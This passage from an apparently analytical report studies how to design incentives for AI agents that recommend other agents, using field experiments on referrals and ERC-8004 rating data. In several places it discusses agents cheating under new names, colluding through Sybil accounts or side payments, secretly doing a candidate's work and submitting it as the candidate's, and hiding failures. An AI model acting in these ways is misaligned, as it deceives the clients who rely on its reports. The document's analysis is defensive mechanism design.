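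### How much a recommender has to lose

Suppose the partner firm's agent earns 2 a round from honest recommendations, in units of $100, and its discount factor is 0.95. Its future earnings from the next round onwards are worth

2 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 38

If cheating would end its career, only a side payment of more than 38 would tempt it. But suppose it can return under a new name, and clients trust the new name after five rounds. It then loses only five rounds of earnings:

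2 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ + 0.95⁵) ≈ 8.6

A cheap new identity removes more than three-quarters of the deterrent, even though the recommender has the same record and clients in both cases. A longer wait restores the deterrent slowly, and deterring a side payment of 20 requires a wait of 15 rounds.

These figures assume that everyone learns about the cheating. If there is only a 50% chance of that, the expected loss after a five-round reset falls to 4.3. Results alone rarely reveal cheating, because 61% of the candidates that a good recommender rejects would succeed anyway. The company could drop any recommender after its first failed referral, but 16% of an honest recommender's referrals fail, so even an honest one would last only about six rounds on average. Its future would be worth about 8 instead of 38, so it would have much less reason to stay honest. It is better for the company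 to check for cheating directly, for example by comparing the recommender's verdicts with measurements of the candidates' quality.

*Tempting the Agent* finds that an agent that cheats can do even better by keeping its old identity than by taking a new one, because part of its record survives. Making it start from nothing generally reduces the number of situations in which cheating benefits it. Proven dishonesty should therefore void the whole record, including its maturity, and the penalty should not fade with time as it does for ordinary failures.

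### What distrust costs honest newcomers

Clients can't tell a cheat with a new name from an honest newcomer, so they have to treat both the same. If they make newcomers wait five rounds, every honest newcomer loses about 9 in earnings, slightly more than the cheat loses.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, argue that some such cost is unavoidable when names are free. In the 1999 version, they model a large population whose members meet in random pairs and can each cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheats get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. In every round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but any player can take a new name.

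If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round, and almost everybody cooperates. If players can change names at will, this strategy fails because a player can cheat, gain 1 and return as a newcomer. Cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes cheat them. A player with a good record then has no reason to abandon it. The average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. If a tenth leave, the population loses about 5% of what full cooperation would give.

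Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Established players must be better off than newcomers by enough to make starting over unattractive, and transferring something from newcomers to established players creates that gap with the least waste. Giving newcomers only low-stakes work at first is less efficient, because nobody receives what the newcomers lose.

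That last conclusion applies less to recommenders. In Friedman and Resnick's model, all players are equally able and a reputation only motivates them. A recommender's early referrals also show how well it judges other agents, so clients learn something during the wait. *Deliberative Curation* uses such a trial period, with new agents contributing to low-stakes topics before they earn the right to review others' work. Withholding a newcomer's bonuses until they add up to a deposit is gentler still, since the newcomer eventually gets the money back.

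### Fees, accountable owners and stakes

The table compares a waiting period with three other remedies when a cheater could gain 20. It assumes that everyone learns about the cheating and that clients trust newcomers at once unless there is a waiting period.

| Remedy | What cheating once costs | What an honest newcomer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 15 rounds | 20.4 | 21.5 in lost earnings |
| Entry fee of 22 | 20.9 (the fee, one round later) | 22 |
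| Record tied to a legally responsible owner | 38 | Proof of identity |
| Stake of 21 | 21 | About 2 a year if capital costs 10% |

An entry fee is simple, because nobody has to decide who cheated. But an honest recommender that pays 22 and earns 2 a round needs 16 rounds to recover its money, so one that expects to make only a few referrals will stay away. Friedman and Resnick show that differences in wealth make this worse, because a fee large enough to deter rich participants from cheating can exclude poor ones. Sharing the fees among existing participants avoids wasting the money, but it doesn't help newcomers who leave before getting their share.

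Tying the record to a responsible owner restores the full deterrent of 38 and lets clients trust newcomers from the start. The owner should be the operator, because one operator can run thousands of agents. This makes the partner firm's agent a safer choice than an anonymous one with the same score, since the firm can't easily change its name and the company could sue it. For owners with good reasons for privacy, Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and certifies a single pseudonym for each marketplace, using encryption that keeps it from learning the pseudonym. An operator could still get around this with a subsidiary or a borrowed identity.

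An owner could also sell its reputation. Identities in the ERC-8004 registries are tokens that owners can transfer, according to Xiong and colleagues, so a buyer could acquire a record it did not earn. A marketplace should start a new record whenever the operator changes.

A stake costs honest newcomers the least, provided they have the money, because they get it back. But unlike a fee, a stake requires someone with the authority to decide whether the recommender cheated, which Friedman and Resnick consider a serious drawback on the internet. The company already has an independent evaluator for the migration, but judging whether a recommendation was dishonest is harder than checking 200 reports.

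Clients can also reduce the gain from dishonesty. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system in which agents extend limited credit to one another, and new providers pay a fee for their first credit line. A payment goes through only if a chain of these credit lines connects the buyer to the seller. The payment ties up part of each line in the chain until the buyer reports on the work, and a bad report permanently uses up that part. Dishonest sellers can therefore take no more from other agents than the credit those agents have extended to them, however good the sellers' ratings look. The company can apply the same idea by accepting a new recommender's advice only on small jobs. If nobody would pay more than 5 for a false recommendation on such a job, even a five-round wait is enough.

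The test with forty known candidates lets a newcomer show sooner that it can judge well. But a cheat that returns under a new name can pass the same test again within hours. The company should therefore use the test to decide whether a newcomer's advice is worth having, and give it larger jobs only as its record or stake grows.

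## Tell good selection from later influence

A success bonus, a deposit and a reputation all depend on how well the recommended agent performs, whatever the reason. If a migration went well because the recommender helped with or supervised it, the result is weak evidence of how the candidate will do alone. In experiments with borrowers and workers, economists have separated screening (choosing good candidates) from shaping (influencing how they perform afterward). We can only infer how far their findings apply to AI agents, but their methods should carry over well.

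### Two recommenders with the same record

Suppose one recommender, the judge, screens as well as before, so 84% of its candidates succeed. Another, the helper, can't tell strong candidates from weak ones, but it reviews every migration and rescues 40% of those that would have failed. Without help, 74% of its candidates would succeed, and its reviews add 0.4 × 26, or about 10 points, which brings its record to 84% too. The helper therefore earns the same bonuses and loses the same deposits as the judge.

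The difference appears when the company rehires a recommended agent without the recommender. The judge's candidates still succeed 84% of the time, but the helper's succeed only 74%. Other clients also get the lower rate if they see the vendor's good results and hire its agent without the helper. If the helper takes part in every job, the company has less reason to care whether the 84% comes from good selection or later help, though a helper that can review one migration closely may not be able to do that for fifty at once.

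A recommender's help can also distort the company's own tests. A weak agent that gets half its scripts right has about a 2% chance of reaching the pass mark of 15 in the twenty-script test. If a recommender corrects 40% of the agent's errors during the test, the agent gets 70% right and its chance of passing rises to 42%.

A recommender that can help with the job after making its recommendation has less reason to investigate candidates first. With a bonus of 10 and a deposit of 40, a recommender that can't help loses an average of 3 by vouching for an unexamined candidate. One that rescues 40% of failures would gain about 2.2, before the cost of the help. Investigating first would raise its profit by only about 0.8, compared with 1.2 for a recommender that can't help. The deposit may therefore attract recommenders that vouch for candidates without examining them and then help to keep the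 job from failing.

### A bonus that changed after the referral

In *Referrals*, Bryan, Karlan and Zinman (2015) measured screening and shaping separately. They worked with Opportunity Finance South Africa, which made small loans to people with salaried jobs. The loans averaged about 3,500 rand ($400), typically lasted nine months and required no collateral. Between February 2008 and July 2009, the lender gave each newly approved borrower one card to pass on to a friend. A friend who brought in the card and got a loan received 40 rand. The referrer could earn 100 rand (about $12) but was not liable for the friend's debt.

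The experiment had three steps:

1. The lender randomly promised each referrer a bonus either for the approval of the friend's loan or for its repayment on time.
2. The referrer chose a friend, and the lender approved or rejected the friend's application.
3. After approving a loan, the lender phoned the referrer. It told a random half of those with an approval bonus that they would get another 100 rand if the friend repaid. It told a random half of those with a repayment bonus that it would pay them at once, whatever happened to the loan. It simply reminded the others of their existing terms.

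This produced four groups:

| | Promised a bonus for approval | Promised a bonus for repayment |
|---|---|---|
| After the call, repayment doesn't affect the bonus | No repayment incentive | Incentive to screen |
| After the call, repayment earns a bonus | Incentive to shape | Incentive to screen and shape |

The surprise separates selection from shaping because the lender called after referrers had chosen their friends. Referrers in the same column of the table chose under the same promise, so any difference in their friends' repayment rates must come from what the referrers did after the call. Comparing the two rows within a column measures this shaping, which Bryan and colleagues call enforcement. They use the term broadly to cover monitoring, social pressure, mutual insurance and direct help.

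Comparing the two groups of referrers in the top row measures screening. Neither group would earn more if the borrower repaid, so neither had a financial reason to press for repayment. If friends chosen under the promise of a repayment bonus still repaid more often, their referrers must have picked better borrowers.

Comparing the two groups in the bottom row is less informative, because a referrer who expects to apply pressure may choose a friend who gives in to it. Bryan and colleagues write the chance of repayment as

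θ + σ × e

where θ is the borrower's chance of repaying without pressure, e is how much pressure the referrer applies and σ is how strongly the borrower responds. A referrer with a repayment bonus has reason to look for a high θ, a high σ or both.

The same choice could arise with migration agents. Suppose one vendor's agent succeeds 84% of the time alone and 88% with the recommender's help, while a rival's succeeds 76% alone and 92% with help. A recommender that plans to help and will earn a bonus for success has a better chance of earning it if it recommends the rival's agent. If the company later uses that agent alone, it will succeed 76% of the time, when the other agent would have succeeded 84% of the time.

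The experiment can detect this kind of selection because it measures shaping twice, once in each column. If the repayment bonus after the call reduces default more among friends chosen under the promise of a repayment bonus than among the other friends, referrers have probably picked people who respond to pressure.

The lender also took precautions that an agent marketplace could copy. It phoned every referrer, in case the contact itself had an effect. The staff who chased late payments were not directly aware which group a borrower was in, and each change to the terms left the referrer better off.

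### What happened to the loans

The lender handed out 4,408 cards. Friends brought back 430, and the lender approved 245 loans. The results were:

| Referrer's incentive | Charged a late-payment penalty | Still owed money at the end of the term | Loan written off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 39% | 21% | 16% |
| To screen | 52% | 23% | 19% |
| To shape | 26% | 10% | 5% |
| To screen and shape | 27% | 15% | 9% |

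Shaping had a large effect. A repayment bonus after the call reduced default from about 20% to 10% on most measures. Bryan and colleagues found that, across the combined groups, the bonus reduced the share of borrowers who still owed money at the end of the term by 9 percentage points, write-offs by 10 and late-payment penalties by 19. The lender kept using the bonus after the experiment.

Social pressure from the referrers seems the most likely explanation for this, though the experiment can't distinguish pressure from practical help. The referrers probably didn't achieve it by sharing the bonus with the borrower. The bonus was about 3% of the average loan, arrived only after repayment and was worth much less than the reduction in default, which Bryan and colleagues put at about 500 rand per loan. In an earlier South African experiment they use for comparison, letting borrowers earn an interest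 rate almost 4 points lower on their next loan improved on-time repayment by only about 2.5 points. Bryan and colleagues don't claim that the borrowers were better off, since the pressure may have been excessive.

The experiment detected no screening effect. In the top row, 23% of friends chosen under the promise of a repayment bonus still owed money at the end, compared with 21% of the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 14 points lower to 17 points higher, so the data can't rule out screening that cuts default by more than half. With only about 55 loans in each group, the experiment had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true fall in default from 20% to 10%.

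Combining all four groups gives a narrower interval, from a default rate about 5 points lower to one 13 points higher. This assumes that shaping works equally well on friends chosen under either promise. A 5-point cut would still be useful to a lender that loses one loan in five.

The evidence that referrers chose friends they could influence is even weaker. The bonus after the call reduced late-payment penalties by 25 points among friends chosen under the promise of a repayment bonus, and by 13 points among the others. That gap would fit this explanation, but the differences in unpaid balances and write-offs go slightly the other way, and none of these differences is statistically significant.

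Referrers seem to have tried to screen. Those promised a repayment bonus were less likely to refer relatives and more likely to refer colleagues or people from their church. But their effort may have added nothing, because the lender already used credit scores. It approved 55% of referred applicants and about 23% of walk-in applicants, so referrers may have known who was creditworthy but told the lender only what it could find out itself. Borrowers with good credit may also simply have friends with good credit.

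A recommender's screening helps the company with the 200 scripts only as far as it catches what the company's own checks miss. If the company already tries every candidate on three scripts, it should measure the recommender's contribution among the candidates that passed that trial.

Referrers who were told by phone that repayment no longer affected their bonus may have concluded that the lender didn't care about repayment. That would have made screening look less effective, and shaping more effective, than they were. Bryan and colleagues checked whether these referrers started to neglect their own loans and found no sign of it.

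### Hiring experiments find better selection

Beaman and Magruder (2012), in *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, isolated screening more simply by paying the whole bonus before the referred friend or relative started work. They recruited 561 men in Kolkata, India, for a short job solving puzzles and paid them 135 rupees ($3), more than the local median daily income. They then invited each man to come back with a male friend or relative who would be good at the puzzles. Some referrers were promised a fixed fee of 60, 80 or 110 rupees, and others 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or 50, depending on how well the person they referred did.

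About 72% of the men returned with a friend. Before the friends started, the researchers told both men in each pair that the referrer would receive the full bonus regardless of the score. Referrers therefore had no financial reason to help their friends or to pay them for trying harder. Any effect of the bonus on the scores had to come from which friends they chose.

The bonus of up to 50 rupees changed whom people chose. Referrers were 8 percentage points more likely to bring a coworker and 7 percentage points less likely to bring a relative. But on average, the people they brought did no better at the puzzles than those brought by men on a fixed fee. The bonus improved referrals only from men who had done well at the puzzles themselves. Among referrers who scored one standard deviation above average, those promised the large bonus brought people who scored about 0.3 standard deviations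 higher than the people brought by those promised a fixed fee. The smaller bonus had no detectable effect.

Beaman and Magruder also asked referrers to predict how many of the four puzzles their friends would solve. When the referrer had scored above average, friends expected to solve all four did about 0.8 standard deviations better than friends expected to solve none. The predictions of below-average referrers were almost unrelated to their friends' results. Not knowing which friends would do well was therefore at least part of the problem, although less able referrers may also have had fewer able friends.

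These findings are compatible with the lending result. Neither experiment found an improvement on average, but the Kolkata experiment did find one after separating strong referrers from weak ones. There could be a similar difference between referrers in the lending experiment.

Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, found that referred workers did better than non-referred workers even when they worked without the referrer. In 2013, they ran three experiments on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work. They hired workers in the Philippines and asked them to recommend others, without paying for the recommendations. They then hired every applicant who asked for $3 an hour or less, including a comparison group that nobody had recommended.

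In one experiment, 435 workers had to visit a website six times over 12 days and answer questions about a table of flights. The researchers sent half the referrers daily reports on their referral's work and implied that a promotion depended on it. They told the other referrers' referrals that their referrer would never see their results. These unmonitored referrals submitted work on 76% of days, compared with 63% for workers nobody had recommended. The rate for monitored referrals was 4 points higher than for unmonitored ones, but the margin of error was about 8 points, so monitoring may have had no effect.

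Four months later, Pallais and Sands offered the same workers a five-day job at what appeared to be a different firm, where none of the referrers worked. Among those who accepted, referred workers submitted 76% of the work and the others 66%. When the job ended, 82% of the referred workers applied to continue, compared with 62% of the others. Adjusting for everything on the workers' online profiles hardly changed these gaps. The recommendations therefore contained information that the profiles did not, and it was still useful when the referrer was absent.

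Diligent referrers recommended people who also worked diligently, including at the new firm. Workers recommended by the least diligent fifth of referrers did worse than workers with no recommendation. The experiment can't show whether diligent people judge others well or just have diligent friends. The Kolkata predictions suggest that better workers also judge others better, though this may not hold for software agents.

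The third experiment found a different kind of influence. Pairs of workers had to agree on a slogan for a public-service announcement, such as one about seat belts. Each partner had information that the other lacked. Referred workers paired with somebody else's referrer submitted matching slogans 34% of the time. For those paired with their own referrer, the figure was about 37 percentage points higher. These pairs also communicated more and spent longer on the task, but adjusting for both did not eliminate their advantage.

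Heath's study of garment factories in Bangladesh offers some evidence for peer pressure. Pallais and Sands report her finding that the wages of referrers and the people they referred tended to change together. In Heath's model, referred workers try harder because the firm will punish their referrer if they do badly. The correlation fits that model, but it could also have other causes, such as both workers benefiting when their part of the factory does well. It is weaker evidence than a randomised change in the referrer's incentives would provide.

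### Why the experiments disagree

The lending and oDesk experiments measured screening against different baselines. Bryan and colleagues tested whether paying for repayment improves the choice of borrower by comparing referrals made under two kinds of bonus. Pallais and Sands compared referred workers with unreferred ones, which tested whether a recommendation contains any information. A recommendation can be informative even if a larger or better-designed bonus would not improve it.

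The lender had also filtered the applicants before anyone could observe how they performed. Pallais and Sands simulate the effect of such filtering with an employer that hires only the more promising half of its applicants. Among all applicants in the flight-website experiment, the share who submitted work was about 15 percentage points higher for referred workers than for the others. If the employer chose using both profiles and recommendations, the gap among the workers it hired would shrink to 3 points. Workers without a recommendation would need a very good profile to be hired, so the few who were hired would perform nearly as well as the referred ones. An analyst who saw only the hired workers might wrongly conclude that recommendations don't help identify good workers.

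The company could make the same mistake with its own records. If it hires unrecommended agents only when their test results are excellent, they will perform about as well as recommended ones, and the recommender will appear to add nothing. To measure what the recommender contributes, the company should fill some low-stakes jobs by choosing at random among acceptable candidates, recommended or not.

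The two experiments probably also produced different results on shaping because their conditions differed. The lender's referrers had months to influence a friend and could earn cash for a specific result. The oDesk referrers had 12 days and only a vague prospect of promotion. Pallais and Sands also excluded referrals who had ever worked in the same room as their referrer, which removed some of the people who would have been easiest to influence. A recommender with a deposit at stake and direct access to the candidate is more like the lender's referrers.

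### How a recommender can influence an AI agent

An AI agent may not care about disappointing a friend, but a recommender has other ways to influence how it performs:

| Form of shaping | Example | What remains when the recommender leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Better instructions | Explains how the new database stores dates | The improvement, if the candidate saves the notes |
| Shared tools | Lets the candidate use its report-comparison software | Nothing, unless the candidate keeps access |
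| Checking output | Finds wrong totals and sends scripts back | Mostly nothing, though the candidate may learn from the corrections |
| Pressure or payment | Threatens to recommend a rival next time, or pays for more tokens | Nothing, unless the vendor still expects referrals |
| Doing the work | Converts the 20 hardest scripts itself | Nothing |

Payment could greatly affect effort. In Sreenivas and Larson's model, the candidate spends more tokens when it keeps a larger share of the output's value, and a recommender could similarly increase effort by giving the vendor part of its own bonus. The next client would pay the vendor less and so get less careful work from the same agent.

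Agents will also differ in how well they respond to help. In DecisionBench, the same information about peers improved one orchestrator's results but was followed by worse results for another. Notes that help one migration agent may therefore confuse another. In the lending experiment's notation, σ varies between agents. A recommender that has worked with several agents may know which ones follow its advice.

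The most misleading form of shaping is when the recommender secretly does the candidate's work. If the recommender converts the 20 hardest scripts and the candidate submits them as its own, the company will overestimate the candidate's ability on the scripts where it matters most. The contract should require the vendor to disclose outside help, and the logs should record which agent produced or changed each script. Help sent through a private channel can still be missing from the logs.

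Pressure can also lead to worse outcomes that are harder to see. A candidate that loses future referrals after every reported failure has a reason to hide its failures. The company should therefore look at both the success rate and how the recommender influences the candidate. Reviewing scripts and sharing notes about the database are usually welcome, but a threat tied to the reported result is risky.

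### Run the same test in an agent marketplace

A marketplace for AI agents could repeat the lending experiment with migrations or other jobs:

1. For each job, it randomly promises the recommender either a fee on hiring or a bonus if the candidate succeeds. It accepts only one name, so that recommending a poor candidate uses up the opportunity to recommend a good one.
2. It hires the named candidate and records the version of the agent.
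3. Before the work starts, it sends every recommender a message about payment. A random half of those promised a hiring fee learn that success will now earn them an extra bonus. A random half of those promised a success bonus receive it at once. The rest get a reminder of their terms.
4. An evaluator that doesn't know which group a job belongs to decides whether the candidate succeeded.

Suppose a recommender that expects only a hiring fee names candidates at random, and one that expects a success bonus uses its 80% accuracy. Either one will rescue 40% of the failures if success affects its pay once the work has begun. The failure rates would be:

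| | Promised a fee on hiring | Promised a success bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Success doesn't affect pay during the job | 26.0% | 15.7% |
| Success earns a bonus during the job | 15.6% | 9.4% |

The top row shows a screening benefit of about 10 points. The columns show that shaping reduces failures by about 10 points among candidates named for a fee and by about 6 among those named for a success bonus. Shaping prevented 40% of the failures in both columns. The reduction in points is smaller for the success-bonus group because better candidates fail less often to begin with, so it doesn't mean that the recommender picked agents that respond less to help. The marketplace should compare percentage reductions as well as differences in points before concluding anything about responsiveness.

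The number of tasks needed in each of two compared groups is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Some examples are:

| Fall in the failure rate | Tasks needed per group |
|---|---|
| From 20% to 10% | About 200 |
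| From 26% to 15.7% | About 240 |
| From 20% to 15% | About 900 |

The test requires 800 tasks, with 200 in each of the four groups. It will tell the marketplace more about shaping than about screening, because the marketplace can combine both columns to measure shaping, but only the top row provides a clean test of screening. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two shaping effects would take about 400 tasks per group, and smaller differences would take far more. Most marketplaces will therefore probably learn little about selection for responsiveness from this test alone.

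Each task should also involve a separate recommendation, so 200 scripts in one migration don't count as 200 tasks. If a recommender names the same vendor for fifty jobs, the results measure the vendor much more than the recommender's general ability to choose. A single company is unlikely to have enough migrations, so a marketplace would have to run the test across many clients, or use smaller jobs.

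A borrower can take out a particular loan only once, but a marketplace can run two copies of the same candidate agent on the same scripts and give the recommender an incentive to help only one of them. Because the job's difficulty and the candidate's ability are the same in both runs, the marketplace needs fewer tasks to measure the recommender's later influence. The two copies must not share memory, and the recommender must not reuse its corrections from one copy on the other.

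The change in payment is harder to keep a surprise when the recommenders are software agents. The lender let each person take part only once, but an operator can run thousands of agents and read all their messages, so it will soon notice that promised bonuses sometimes turn into immediate payments. A recommender that expects to be paid immediately has less reason to choose carefully.

The marketplace can announce a lottery instead. It might tell recommenders promised a hiring fee that they have a 20% chance of also getting a success bonus, and tell those promised a success bonus that it has an 80% chance of still depending on the result. The odds have to differ, because with a 50% chance in both groups, every recommender would have the same reason to choose well. With 20% and 80%, the two groups' incentives to screen differ by only 60% as much as with a full surprise. Two of the four groups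 formed by the promise and the lottery result would also be small, so the test would need more jobs.

A company that cares only about screening can copy the Kolkata experiment. It promises half the recommenders a fixed fee and half a success bonus, then pays everyone in full before the work starts. This halves the number of tasks, but it has the same problem that the early payment is no longer a surprise after the first round. A recommender may also still have a reason to help, such as protecting its reputation. Bryan and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their experiment, because borrowers had an ongoing relationship with the lender.

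### Run the candidate without the recommender

Cutting off contact between the recommender and the candidate gives a more direct answer than changing the recommender's pay. When the partner firm's agent names a candidate, the vendor saves a copy of the candidate, including its prompt, tools and memory. The vendor then gives that copy a set of test scripts in an environment where the recommender can't send messages, edit files or provide tools. The new firm in Pallais and Sands' experiment similarly separated workers from the people who had referred them.

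The scripts should be new to both agents, so that the recommender can't have passed on the answers. Beaman and Magruder used two versions of their puzzles for the same reason. The company should also avoid telling the candidate which agent recommended it, because the candidate might work harder to return the favour. In Witte's job-referral experiment, some invited workers know who referred them, some can return the favour without knowing who it was, and some can do neither. An agent marketplace could vary the same conditions if it suspects that agents favour those that recommend them.

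A test before the job measures the candidate that the recommender actually picked, but it misses improvements that last. If the recommender's notes stay in the candidate's memory, the company will benefit from them on the next migration too. It can measure this by running the candidate alone again after the job, on another set of scripts. Suppose the average results for a group of recommended agents are as follows:

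| Test | Success rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Agents chosen at random, alone | 74% | |
| Recommended agents before the job, alone | 76% | 2 points from screening |
| Recommended agents after the job, alone | 82% | 6 points that last |
| Recommended agents with the recommender's help | 90% | 8 points that disappear without it |

A record based only on the assisted jobs would show 90%, which makes the recommender look 16 points better than a random choice. Only 2 of those points come from picking better candidates. The company should expect 82% if it rehires these agents without the recommender's help, and little more than 74% if it asks the recommender about vendors the recommender can't help.

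Some of the lasting improvement may come from practice on the job, and the recommender shouldn't get credit for that. The company can estimate the effect of practice by giving the same job to another copy of each agent without the recommender. If those copies reach 79% in the later test, practice accounts for 3 of the 6 points. The later test applies only to agents that keep their memory, because the lasting improvement is lost if the vendor starts a fresh copy for every client.

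Testing candidates alone also lets the company measure screening with fewer recommendations. With twenty scripts per candidate, it needs about 43 recommendations per group to detect that a success bonus has turned a guesser into a good judge, compared with about 240 if it relies on whether each migration succeeds. The two groups of 43 require roughly 1,700 script conversions in total, which is practical as long as software can compare the reports.

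The company should then record the results with and without help separately in the vendor's record, and note what kind of help the candidate received. It can also pay for the two services separately. The recommender's fee for choosing should depend on how the candidate does alone, while its fee for helping can depend on the finished job. In the example above, continued help raises the success rate from 82% to 90%, so the company could pay up to $400 to keep the recommender involved in a migration worth $5,000.

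## Prevent fake and purchased recommendations

A deposit of 40 makes it unprofitable for a recommender to vouch for a candidate it has rejected, but only if the recommender bears the loss alone. A candidate that stands to gain enough from the job can cover the loss, and an owner that controls both agents doesn't need to arrange a payment. The condition for deterring such deals comes from theory. The evidence on fake accounts comes from a large public record of ratings of AI agents, and the evidence on limiting damage comes from a prototype and simulated attacks.

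### Four forms of collusion

Sybil identities are accounts that look separate but have one controller. The vendor could open thirty of them and have each one praise its migration agent. In mutual vouching, separate owners endorse each other regardless of the quality of the work. A side payment is money or favours that a candidate gives a recommender outside the scheme. Unspoken coordination requires no agreement or payment. Two recommenders that often assess each other's candidates may each learn that giving a harsh verdict leads to receiving one, and both may stop giving them.

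| Form | What the data may show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sybil identities | Accounts with one source of money that open together and give the same scores | Unrelated customers of one exchange or platform |
| Mutual vouching | Endorsements that circle within a group, with few from outside | Firms that often work together |
| Side payment | A recommender that judges well in general but is wrong about one vendor | Favouritism, or a vendor whose agents are hard to judge |
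| Unspoken coordination | Few rejections among parties that meet often, and retaliation after a rejection | Good candidates, or similar models that agree |

Reciprocal links are common in ordinary trade, so they are weak evidence of mutual vouching. Zhang and colleagues built a graph of payments between owners of registered agents on Ethereum to test their payment system, AgentValve, and 41% of the links in the graph were reciprocal. A group is more suspicious if its members praise each other highly but do badly when an independent evaluator measures their work.

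A side payment may leave no trace in the ratings, so the company has to look at the recommender's mistakes. An honest recommender with 80% accuracy approves 20% of weak candidates. If its mistakes are independent, it has about a 1 in 600 chance of approving at least five of six weak agents from one vendor. The mistakes may not be independent, because agents from one vendor often share a model and may mislead the recommender in the same way. To check, the company can send the same files again with neutral codes in place of names. If the recommender now rejects the weak agents, it could judge them all along, and the vendor's name changed its verdict. The cause could be a payment or unpaid favouritism, and only financial records or an admission would show which.

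To address unspoken coordination, the company can collect all the recommenders' verdicts at the same time and never reveal who gave which one. If rejections then become more common, recommenders were probably withholding some of them for fear of retaliation.

### When a false vouch benefits both sides

Suppose the vendor and the recommender both know that the vendor's agent succeeds only half the time. The vendor makes a profit of 30 from being hired, in units of $100, whether or not the migration succeeds. With a bonus of 10 and a deposit of 40, the recommender expects to lose 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 10 = 15 by vouching for the agent. Acting alone, it would refuse. But the vendor gains 30, so together they gain 15, and any side payment from the vendor between 15 and 30 makes both better off.

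In general, a recommender and a candidate gain jointly from a false vouch if

π + q × b − (1 − q) × d > 0

where π is the candidate's profit from being hired, q is its true chance of success, b is the bonus and d is the deposit. The size of the side payment doesn't appear because it only moves money between the two.

The company could raise the deposit to 70 and leave the bonus at 10. The joint gain is then 30 + 5 − 35 = 0. But the vouching threshold d/(b + d) rises to 70/80, or 87.5%. A recommender with a favourable judgement estimates only 84%, so it stays silent, and the company loses honest recommendations as well as false ones.

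Doubling both payments avoids this. With a bonus of 20 and a deposit of 80, the joint gain is 30 + 10 − 40 = 0 and the threshold stays at 80%:

| Bonus | Deposit | Vouching threshold | Joint gain from vouching for a weak agent | Honest profit from vouching for an approved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 80% | 15 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 70 | 87.5% | 0 | −2.6, so it stays silent |
| 20 | 80 | 80% | 0 | 4.3 |

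The company can calculate the stake for any job. If it wants a threshold of t, the joint gain equals π − (t − q)(b + d), which falls to zero when

b + d = π / (t − q)

In the example, that is 30/0.3 = 100, and 80% of it is the deposit. In practice, the company would set the stake slightly higher, since at exactly zero the pair has nothing to lose. A larger stake also makes honest recommendations more expensive. If the company keeps lost deposits, each approved candidate now costs the company 4.3 on average, so the recommendation is worth buying only for migrations worth more than about $4,200.

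This condition works equally well if one owner secretly controls both the recommender and the vendor. A false vouch would bring the two accounts a combined gain of zero at most, so the owner has no reason to make it. The company doesn't need to find out who controls the accounts.

### Where larger stakes fall short

The company usually doesn't know the vendor's profit. If the hiring profit is 45 instead of 30, or a first job leads to another worth 15 to the vendor, the joint gain returns to 15 even with the doubled payments. Access to the company's data could be worth far more. To be cautious, the company could assume that the whole price is profit. For a $5,000 migration, that requires a bonus of 33 and a deposit of 133, so the recommender would have to deposit more than twice the price of the job.

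Candidates closer to the threshold are also harder to deter. Suppose the two sides know only that the recommender's judgement is unfavourable, so the agent has a 61% chance of success. With a bonus of 20 and a deposit of 80, a false vouch costs the recommender only 19, and the pair still gains 11. Deterring it takes a total stake of 157, or 600 for an agent with a 75% chance of success. No affordable stake deters every false vouch, but the false vouches that remain profitable do less damage.

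The condition also depends on the evaluator. If the evaluator hid failures as often as the auditors in Gujarat did, a weak agent would appear to succeed 82.5% of the time. The recommender would earn 2.5 by vouching for that agent, and the joint gain would be 32.5.

Reducing the vendor's profit from a bad job may be cheaper. Suppose the vendor charges $5,000 and its costs are $2,000. If the company pays only when the migration succeeds, the vendor's expected profit from a weak agent, in hundreds of dollars, falls from 30 to 0.5 × 50 − 20 = 5. Even with the original bonus of 10 and deposit of 40, the pair would lose 10 by colluding. A vendor with a strong agent would lose 5 in expected profit and probably raise its price. It would also have to wait for its money if some failures appear late.

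Asking several recommenders instead of one may not prevent bribery. If the company secretly picks one of five recommenders at random, a vendor that pays in advance has to bribe all five. But a vendor that pays only after a successful referral can promise all five the same reward and pay only one. Secret random choice therefore works best against payments in advance.

### What ERC-8004 checks

The condition on stakes doesn't help in a system where recommenders have no stake, which is how the largest public record of opinions about AI agents works. ERC-8004 is a standard for describing and rating agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. Its announcement, *ERC-8004*, describes three lightweight registries and leaves the logic of particular applications to outside software:

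- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that lists its services.
- The reputation registry stores ratings from clients. A rating consists of a number, two free-text tags and an optional link to a file with more details.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. Xiong and colleagues found no live version of it on the blockchains they studied.

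Anyone with a blockchain account can submit a rating without a deposit or any proof of having hired the agent. The contract's only rule against self-promotion is that an agent's registered owner or operator can't rate it. An owner can get around this by opening a new account and sending it a few cents.

*ERC-8004* deliberately omits a deposit. In the public discussion of the standard, one participant argued that a built-in deposit would suit too few uses of agents, and that deposits could be a separate standard. The specification states that an average of unfiltered ratings is vulnerable to Sybil identities, and relies on other services to filter reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to judge reviewers' reputations did not yet exist.

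The average has another weakness because a rating can be almost any number. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, one more rating of

(n + 1)τ − n × m

moves the mean to any target τ. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its score to zero. A median, or a limit on the size of each rating, would prevent this.

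### Who wrote the ratings

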